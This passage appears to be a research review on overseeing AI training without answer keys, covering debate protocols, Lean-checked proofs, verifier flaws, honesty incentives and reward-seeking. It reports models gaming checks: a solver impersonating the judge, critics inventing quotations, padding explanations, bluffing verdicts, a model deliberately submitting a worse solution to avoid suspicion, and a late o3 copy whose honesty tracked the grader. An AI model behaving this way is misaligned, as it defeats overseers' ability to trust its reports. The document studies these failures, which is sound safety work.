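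MCC can fall without reward hacking, because a model that improves may leave only subtle mistakes for the judge to catch. In this experiment, though, the model's accuracy also fell, and its solutions contained obvious tricks. It inserted commentary that pretended to come from the judge or a critic, and it declared some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic about 90% of the time, and by 60% it almost always did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

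Removing such tricks might not be enough. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes similar training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where model judges were also easy to exploit, but the solutions that fooled them were ordinary wrong ones.

Debate kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the model's peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly.

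### What the 45% measures

The 45% of the gap that debate recovered comes from peak accuracies on held-out problems of 74.74% with debate, 72.63% with the judge alone and 77.30% with the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

That is about 21 more correct answers per 1,000 problems. The percentage is uncertain partly because the 77.30% comes from a single training run. If the true figure were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

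They rightly consider debate's stability more important than the two extra points, because they needed the answer key to locate the peaks. Someone training on questions without answers wouldn't know when to stop, and with the judge alone would probably train past the peak while the reward was still rising.

Debate also helped a weaker judge, which had its reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the MCC was most stable in debates with a rebuttal, less stable in debates without one, and least stable with the judge alone. Rebuttals had added nothing with the normal judge, but with the weaker judge and a rebuttal, the model's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached in ordinary debate with the normal judge.

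In debates with the weakened judge, critics made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Solvers replied in capital letters and accused the critic. The model in training still got better at mathematics, so the protocol worked as a source of reward, but this way of arguing would be undesirable in a research assistant.

In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to a similar peak, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They acknowledge that this is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has already learned.

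They also compared the reward on training problems with the reward on held-out ones. The difference was much larger with the answer key than with the judge. What the model learned from the judge carried over better to new problems, but part of what it learned was how to fool the judge. When they repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems, the difference grew a lot for the answer key and only slightly for the judge. They conclude that fooling a judge generalizes more easily than mathematics does, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the model a habit it uses on other problems too.

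### When the critic fools the judge

In the first attempts at debate, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but they think debate training probably produces a critic that hacks the judge by default. The limits also stop an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake.

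The underlying problem is that the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. One version of its instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. It pointed out real gaps, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment on MATH, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques. Both can happen at once because the solver can improve as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, if the critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, the judge still accepts correct solutions three times as often, so the solver can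 keep improving even though most verdicts on correct solutions are wrong.

Problem difficulty may explain part of the difference. The model in the MATH experiment could already solve most of the problems, and the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one), apparently to make room for improvement. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real mistakes to find and can increase its reward only by inventing some. On harder problems, honest criticism is rewarded more often. But Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and still needed the word limits, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

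### Debate without training

Many researchers study debate without training the debaters, which takes less compute. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer to the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task tested, including mathematics, when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Random assignment makes consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

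In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let models choose their positions on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the proposed answers worked at least as well as either. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible, and debate made this worse.

By May, Elasky and colleagues had changed the format so that one model proposed an answer and a critic, free to agree, assessed it. This form of debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. For one of the pairs where debate didn't help, they reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. The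 judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added competition mathematics. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing right answers with one for recognizing wrong answers. A judge that always agrees gets a low macro-F1 even if most answers are right. In one case on logic puzzles, such a judge would have been 60.8% accurate but had a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The results on mathematics were:

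| Model and judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate beats a one-sided defence (consultancy) in all three rows, but in two of them the judge does at least as well when it sees only the answer. Much of debate's apparent benefit on mathematics therefore comes from comparing it with a defence that misleads the judge. Debate's lead also depends on the measure used. For the first pair, it is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 points in plain accuracy.

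The judges may also have been copying the critic. In the first pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. This does little harm here, because the critic is good and has no incentive to mislead. It would be disastrous in Google DeepMind's training, where the critic gets more reward for every rejection. A commenter made the related objection that a critic that is free to agree is part of a better grading system rather than an opponent in a debate.

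The research group Arcadia Alignment tried to imitate the effects of training without training a model. For each of 28 questions in code, logic puzzles and Lean proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew several of the 50 solutions at random, with replacement, and submitted the one the judge scored highest. With ten draws, the solver would submit the highest-scoring of all 50 solutions with a probability of 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw. Drawing more solutions selects more strongly for those the judge scores highly, much as longer training would.

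On code, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. Rebuttals helped on code and logic puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs, where letting the solver think longer helped more than any debate.

This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's preliminary finding that debate against a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, so the critic had to train alongside the solver. The most likely explanation is that a long training run lets a solver learn what a fixed critic tends to miss, while picking the best of ten or twenty solutions doesn't. Arcadia Alignment also had too few questions to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

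The studies may disagree about rebuttals because their judges differed. Rebuttals helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge but not its normal one, which could work through many of the problems itself. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, even in the pairs where debate helped. The judges in those pairs usually did their own checking, and further argument rarely changed their verdicts once they had seen the first critique.

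### Human judges on other subjects

All these judges were AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also had people judge debates, on unfamiliar developments in science and technology such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

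People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterward. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and its final accuracy was 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. In another protocol, which weighted several people's votes differently, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

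Results were mixed when the judges were models. When researchers did not try to give the models a prior view, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so a persuasive argument for the false statement could lower their accuracy more than that of people who were mostly guessing. The experiment is a useful check because it involves people and has nothing to do with mathematics. But nobody had trained the debaters against human judges, so we can learn little from it about how people would cope with a critic like the one that learned to exploit Google DeepMind's judge.

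### Using Lean to label ordinary proofs

In Google DeepMind's experiment, an answer counted as right even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. A research-level proof often has no final answer to compare at all. The earlier solution was to pay people to label individual steps, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues did for about 800,000 of them. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, get labels from Lean instead:

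1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in which each sentence has a matching step in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean, so it can't repair its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the steps in order. Every step before the first failure counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second model decides whether the failure was a mathematical mistake or only a problem with the Lean code. It can try once to repair faulty syntax. The researchers keep a failed proof only if the mistake appears to be mathematical.

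This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The researchers used these labelled proofs to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find mistakes in proofs written in ordinary language. The model is never given Lean code.

The reward for this training discourages the model from giving every step the same label. Let R₁ be the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, and R₂ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof with a mistake, the reward is 0.7 × R₁ × R₂, plus 0.3 if the model rejects the proof overall. Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong, and the model flags only the last one and rejects the proof. Then R₁ = 1, R₂ = 1/2 and the reward is 0.65. If the model instead labels every step incorrect, R₁ = 0 and the reward is only 0.3.

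On 200 held-out proofs, the share in which the model labelled every step correctly rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same model trained on the human labels reached 60.3%. Training it to solve problems by rewarding correct final answers made it much better at solving them but left its share of correctly labelled proofs almost unchanged, at 48.3%.

The Lean-trained model also beat the one trained on human labels in three of four outside tests. But when choosing among 16 attempts at an International Mathematical Olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

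The labels are much more reliable when Lean accepts a step than when it rejects one. In a blind check of 99 proofs, before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct but found no mistake in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In many of those 20, the mathematics was sound and only the Lean code had failed. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that were mostly harmless, but in the two largest categories they kept, Claude still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. The labels are much noisier than Lean's own verdicts because a model has to decide what each rejection means. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train on the same proofs with labels from an ordinary model judge, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from Lean.

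### Checking the wrong claim

Lean can also mislead when it accepts a proof. For example, the argument "n is even, so n² is divisible by 8, so n² is divisible by 4" has a false first conclusion, since n = 2 gives n² = 4. But if a system uses Lean to check only whether n² is divisible by 4 for every even n, Lean will accept a proof, and the system may conclude that the argument is sound. The system has checked a real theorem but not the step that was wrong, which *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a locality mismatch.

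A system can also pick the right step to check but translate it incorrectly into Lean. If the Lean version wrongly assumes that n is divisible by 4, then n² is divisible by 8, and the false step appears to have passed.

FaithSieve splits a proof into small steps, each with its own assumptions and goal, and checks only the suspicious steps and a few before them. A model translates the claims into Lean, and a semantic gate, which also relies on a model, scores how faithful each translation is. The system tries to prove the claim or its negation only if the score is high enough. If it runs out of time, it treats the claim as unresolved, not false.

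The researchers tested FaithSieve on 350 proofs of olympiad-style problems, in which experts had marked the first mistake, if any. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model:

| Method | First mistake located correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the proof directly | 72.3% |
| FaithSieve | 81.4% |
| FaithSieve with a looser semantic gate | 70.9% |
| FaithSieve without the small steps | 60.9% |

Here "located correctly" includes recognizing that a proof has no mistake. Both versions in the last two rows did worse than the model that read the proof without Lean's help. Lean's verdicts improved the result only when the system chose carefully which claims to check.

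Human experts reviewed 135 translations and found that the gate had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones and 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones, so about one in nine accepted translations was wrong. The unfaithful ones it accepted included trivial statements, weakened claims and claims with extra assumptions. The translated proofs were GPT-4o's attempts to be correct, but a model trained to get past FaithSieve could look for steps that tend to be mistranslated.

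### Questions without answers

The most useful result for questions without an answer key is that debate kept accuracy near its peak, although Kenton and colleagues had to adjust their protocol before it worked. People could spot one of the failures without knowing any answers, because a critic that wins almost every debate is suspicious. A solver that slowly learns to fool the judge is much harder to notice, because the rising reward looks like progress.

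*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) suggests instead making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it is assessing. The paper traces the problem to a blind spot that judges share when they have no reference answer, and using larger or more varied judges doesn't remove it. Committing to an answer first should work well for problems the judge can solve, but it offers little protection on the questions that matter most for scalable oversight, where the judge's own answer would often be wrong.

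Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend their method to other work that a program can partly check, using software tests or scientific simulators in place of Lean. For a research paper, this could catch a faulty calculation or a program that doesn't do what the text claims. It wouldn't catch an experiment that fails to answer the paper's question, which was one of the main faults in the AI-written papers that experts rejected.

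Developers could also mix problems with known answers into training on open-ended work and track the judge's MCC on those problems. If fooling a judge generalizes as easily as Google DeepMind's results suggest, a model that learned to impersonate the judge in its essays would probably do the same in its mathematics, and the MCC would fall. But a model that learned to flatter the judge's political views might never do so in a mathematical solution, in which case the MCC would not reveal the flattery.

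## Whether models trained on checkable problems stay honest elsewhere

Mixing checkable problems into training helps only if a model behaves much the same on those problems as on the rest of its work. Developers already rely on a similar assumption when they use RLVR to train models on mathematics and code, since people then ask the same models for advice, summaries and research that no program can check.

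Training a model on formal proofs might also make it better at other tasks, such as planning experiments. It might make the model more honest elsewhere, so that a model never rewarded for a false proof also avoids false claims in its reports. Or the model might learn to predict what will be rewarded and do that, in which case it would behave well only where it expects a good check.

The evidence on skill is mixed. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct final answers, it became much better at solving problems but no better at finding mistakes in proofs. But people can often tell when a model lacks a skill, as the experts who rejected AI-written papers did. They have a harder time telling when a model is misleading them, so the other two possibilities matter more for oversight.

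### What a perfect checker never examines

A perfect checker never rewards a wrong answer to the question it checks, but it can reward a submission that includes other false claims. For example, a model might submit a Lean proof with a note saying that it also tested the theorem on a million cases. Lean's kernel checks only the proof, so the model earns the same reward whether or not it ran the test.

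The notes can still change during training, because an unrewarded trait can spread if it tends to accompany a rewarded one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. In the toy model, reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. A trait that didn't affect reward still became more common if it was positively correlated with quality, and less common if it was negatively correlated.

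Suppose a model sounds confident in 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If half its answers are right, it sounds confident 50% of the time. If training raises the share of right answers to 90% and changes nothing else, it sounds confident 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the time. This increase is reasonable on the training problems, but the model may use the same tone on questions where it has not improved.

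The model's written reasoning also goes unchecked if only the answer earns reward. Koller proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) that RLVR allows this reasoning to drift without limit from ordinary language, whereas training on written examples does not. In his experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn new kinds of reasoning. He also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, so developers who want readable reasoning may have to accept a less capable model.

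Checking only answers can directly reward bad reasoning. Suppose a model has to find the rule that accepts 4, 10 and 22 but rejects 7 and 13. The intended rule is that even numbers pass, but a model could just list the five numbers with their labels. A program that tests the answer only on those five numbers will accept the list because every label is correct, even though the list doesn't give a general rule. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which models trained with RLVR often took this shortcut.

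### Paying for a claim that no test can confirm

A failing input proves that a Python function has a bug, but no set of tests can confirm that the function is correct. A trainer who wants a model to say when a function is correct may therefore have to reward that claim without verifying it.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what models learn from this kind of reward:

- The verdict "correct" always earns b.
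- The verdict "buggy" earns r if the model gives an input that reveals a bug.
- The verdict "buggy" earns nothing if the input doesn't reveal one.

If a program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r if the model finds a suitable input, which it does with probability p, so it earns pr on average. This suggests that honesty should survive training if pr is greater than b.

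Most of the experiments used logic puzzles, for which the researchers had an exact checker. Each puzzle has facts, rules and a goal. Suppose the facts are A and B, and the rules are "A and B give C" and "D gives E". The goal E can't be derived, and a model can certify this by listing everything that can be derived, which is A, B and C. A program confirms that the rules add nothing to the list and that E isn't on it. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for an unproved claim that a goal is derivable, to imitate the unchecked verdict on code.

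Before this training, a model with 3 billion parameters gave a valid list in 77% of its attempts. If a valid list earns a reward of r and a bluff earns b, the model should therefore stay honest if r/b is above 1/0.77 ≈ 1.30. With b = 1 and r = 1.2, an attempt earns 0.77 × 1.2 = 0.924 on average. In a group of five attempts and three bluffs, the expected average reward is (5 × 0.924 + 3)/8 ≈ 0.953. Bluffs earn more than this and attempts earn less on average, so GRPO reinforces bluffing. With r = 1.4, an attempt earns 1.078 on average, which is more than a bluff earns, so GRPO reinforces honesty.

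This calculation leaves out the puzzles whose goals really are derivable. Rewarding "derivable" on those makes the model more likely to give that verdict on every puzzle. Under some simplifying assumptions, a training step makes the model more honest only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards puzzles on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the derivable puzzles relative to the pull from the others. A puzzle's pull is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model answers "underivable". h(1 − h) is 0.25 when h is 50% and about 0.01 when h is 1%. So κ shrinks as the model becomes sure of its verdicts on the derivable puzzles, leaving the simple comparison with the model's current success rate.

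In the main experiment, 1 + κ began at about 3.7, so runs with pr/b slightly above 1 became less honest before they recovered. At pr/b values of 1.07 and 1.25, the share of underivable puzzles that the model called underivable fell from 99% to 84–94%, then rose to 94–98%.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple threshold in four settings with logic puzzles, two with code and one with school arithmetic. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as the model giving an honest verdict on at most 20% of the problems where it could bluff.

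Just below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the model's attempts improve before bluffing replaces them. All four runs that started at pr/b = 0.95 fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to 68–85%. The model's success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought pr/b to about 1.07.

The researchers repeated these runs but replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r for the honest verdict 77% of the time, whether or not the attempt was valid. The expected reward was the same at the start, but the model gained nothing by making better attempts, and every run collapsed. This is good evidence that an exact checker can protect honesty by teaching the model to make better attempts, so that honest verdicts are rewarded more often.

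The results on code were less precise. Both models collapsed at pr/b = 0.95 and stayed honest at 2, but at 1.25 they fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. On arithmetic, the safe answer was "I don't know", which earned 0, while a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost λ. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering should earn more than 0 on average as long as λ is below 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.3. When the penalty was far above that threshold, the model learned to say "I don't know" even to problems it could solve.

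Increasing the reward for honesty doesn't always help. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognized most buggy programs but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At pr/b = 2, the figures were 79% and 78%. The researchers had estimated that if pr/b exceeded about 2.2, the reward for finding bugs would also push the model to report bugs that aren't there.

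Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the collapsed models could still tell the puzzles apart by reading their internal activity with a simple probe, fitted before the training and left unchanged. In ten collapsed models, a random derivable puzzle still scored higher on the probe than a random underivable one 92–99% of the time. The researchers call this bluffing because the models still represented the difference, but their answers no longer reflected it.

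Such a probe would be hard to use for oversight because its scores had shifted. At the original cutoff, the probe misclassified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. Finding a new cutoff would require problems with known answers.

If both verdicts have certificates, a simpler solution is to reward only claims that come with a valid one. In runs that gave a reward of 1 for a valid certificate of either kind and 0 for an unproved claim, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest. A mathematics trainer can do the same by rewarding only Lean proofs of a statement or its negation. Where only one verdict has a certificate, as with code, the trainer has to choose the rewards carefully. These experiments are a limited guide to that choice because the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and many of the results come from single runs.

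### Training with flawed checkers

In the logic experiments, the checker was exact and the trainers chose to reward one unchecked claim. In other settings, the checker itself may be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such errors in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained models with flawed checkers and scored the same answers with an exact checker that did not affect the reward.

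The models had to explain decisions made by a gate, a set of rules that allows or blocks actions by AI agents. Each decision depends on ten features of an action, such as which tool the agent would use and what permissions it has. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined any decision.

The exact score rewards an explanation for citing the features that matter and no others. If three features explain a decision and the model cites eight, including those three, its recall is 3/3 and its precision is 3/8. The score combines them as 2 × 1 × 0.375/(1 + 0.375) ≈ 0.55. One flawed scoring method checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. It gave full marks for the same eight features, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added.

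The researchers started from a model with 4 billion parameters that scored 0.73 on gates outside its training set. Where two results appear below, they come from separate runs:

| What the checker rewarded | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| The right features and no others (exact) | 0.84, 0.91 |
| The same, but with one of the gate's rules missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| The right features, as identified by a language model | 0.87 |
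| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.71 |
| All the right features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.69 |
| The right features, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| A sufficient set of features | 0.67, 0.64 |

With the sufficiency checker, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the flawed checker rated the trained model at 0.94 while the exact score fell to 0.67. Checking only the decision failed for a different reason, which was that the model almost always stated the decision correctly. In 137 of 150 training steps, every answer in a group earned the same reward, so GRPO had no learning signal.

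GRPO compares answers within a group, so a checker with inaccurate scores did little harm as long as it usually scored the better of two explanations higher. Before training, the researchers measured how often each checker scored the worse explanation higher. The sufficiency checker did so about 21% of the time, and the checker that looked only at the decision did so 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

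Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten more times, varying the model, the software and other settings. Each time, the exact score was lower than after training with the exact checker, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. They tested several explanations for the smaller gap, and none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

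They also tested some of the trained models on real access policies the models had not seen. The model trained with the sufficiency checker still cited nearly every feature. Because so many features mattered in these policies, its combined score was the highest of any version, and someone looking only at that score would have missed the padding. Training with the exact checker brought no significant improvement here, so padding carried over more clearly than careful explanation did.

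Moya and colleagues produced a more extreme failure by deliberately using a checker that was easy to fool. A small model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. They had already trained the model on data that included copied hints. After RLVR, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

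They then had a perfect auditor tell the trainer whether accepted answers were correct, and changed the training to make the mistakes it found less likely. With every accepted answer audited, 97.2% of the final answers were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

Without audits, a trainer may be unable to tell that anything is wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a situation in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the checker gives the same rewards in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same records. No method that uses only those records can tell the situations apart, however much data it has. A person who reads the answers and knows some mathematics has extra information, so the theorem doesn't rule out that person spotting a copied hint.

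The experiment was designed to produce a failure, so the 2.2% is little evidence of how often ordinary RLVR goes wrong. In simpler simulations, the outcome depended on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, training made the model more accurate. With 30% wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout. A trainer could therefore learn a lot about the risk by auditing some answers before starting.

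### Whether models learn to seek reward

The models in these experiments may have learned narrow tricks without any concept of a checker. A more general habit, called reward-seeking, would be to work out what the grader rewards and do that. When the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one whose goal is to do the task properly, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

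Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
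3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how far each followed the grader's supposed preference.

The researchers conveyed the preferences through documents rather than a prompt, because a model might recognize the test and side with users to look good. The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because models given only the grader's preference tended to assume that users shared it. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

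The researchers applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

One test involved honesty. The model had promised a supervisor something that it could keep only by failing to complete a task. Here is how often it broke the promise:

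| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. When it believed that honesty earned reward, it kept its promise more often than the early copy did, so it had not become less honest in every case. This dependence is worse for oversight than a fixed tendency to lie, because a test of honesty would look to the model like an occasion when honesty earns reward.

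The documents may have had other effects. Both sets made broken promises much rarer on the early copy, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two columns partly corrects for this. Production training also uses many graders, some of which can be fooled, so the results don't show whether training with only exact checkers would have had the same effect. Grader quality probably matters, because when Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

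Other evidence comes from models' written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI found that by the end of capability training, a model's reasoning about tests could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. Such a model may also recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude that following them earns the reward.

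### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trick for passing one kind of coding test works only on those tests, but reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, is useful on every kind of task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, split evenly among 100 kinds of task that each have their own trick. Training can reinforce each trick on only 100 attempts, but it can reinforce reward-seeking on all 10,000. If all the attempts were on one kind of task, training could reinforce that task's trick as often as reward-seeking.

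*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework would let researchers test such arguments.

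If the checkers are accurate, doing each task as intended also works everywhere. Suppose a model can solve 60% of its problems and gets a reward of 1 for each accepted answer. If every checker is exact, its average reward is 0.6 whether it tries to do the task or only to get the reward. If 5% of the checkers accept an easy trick, a reward-seeking model can get 1 on those tasks and average 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.62 overall. Exact checkers remove this advantage but don't penalize reward-seeking, so training with them could leave a model that already seeks reward unchanged.

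Training might also favour motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking has no special advantage over related motives, such as caring about the credit that training assigns to each action. These motives could look the same in training but lead to different behaviour later, which makes it hard to predict what a model would do once nobody was grading it.

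### Whether cheating spreads

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic as evidence that training a model on overt reward hacking makes it behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the hack, so using it doesn't violate instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this reduces the spread but doesn't reliably prevent it.

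*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberately flawed rewards, including one in which models could tamper with the reward and one in which they graded themselves. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. AlphaEvolve similarly exploited faulty scoring programs, but in these games training changes the model itself, so the habit can carry over to other tasks.

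How far reward hacking spreads beyond the training examples seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

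In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

Trainers can also reward honesty about uncertainty. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Damani and colleagues that adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers. The model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and loses the square of the difference between that confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average if it gives a confidence of 0.7, and 0.30 if it always gives 1. The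 score therefore rewards truthful reports of confidence, but trainers can calculate it only for questions with known answers.

The problems used in training matter too. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Song and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline mathematics problems that have no answer. The original training had never rewarded declining. Including such problems in training, and rewarding refusal only on those, restored the models' tendency to decline them.

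The most direct evidence that good behaviour can spread to new areas comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The trained models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvement persisted when people tried to make the models misbehave.

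This is encouraging, but the models were rewarded for honest behaviour itself, so it doesn't show that training on proofs alone would make a model truthful about anything else. A model that only seeks reward would also do well on many of these benchmarks if it had learned that graders value honesty. To test for this, researchers could give the models documents in which the grader prefers a confident lie, and check whether Jagadeesh and colleagues' training makes them less likely to tell one.
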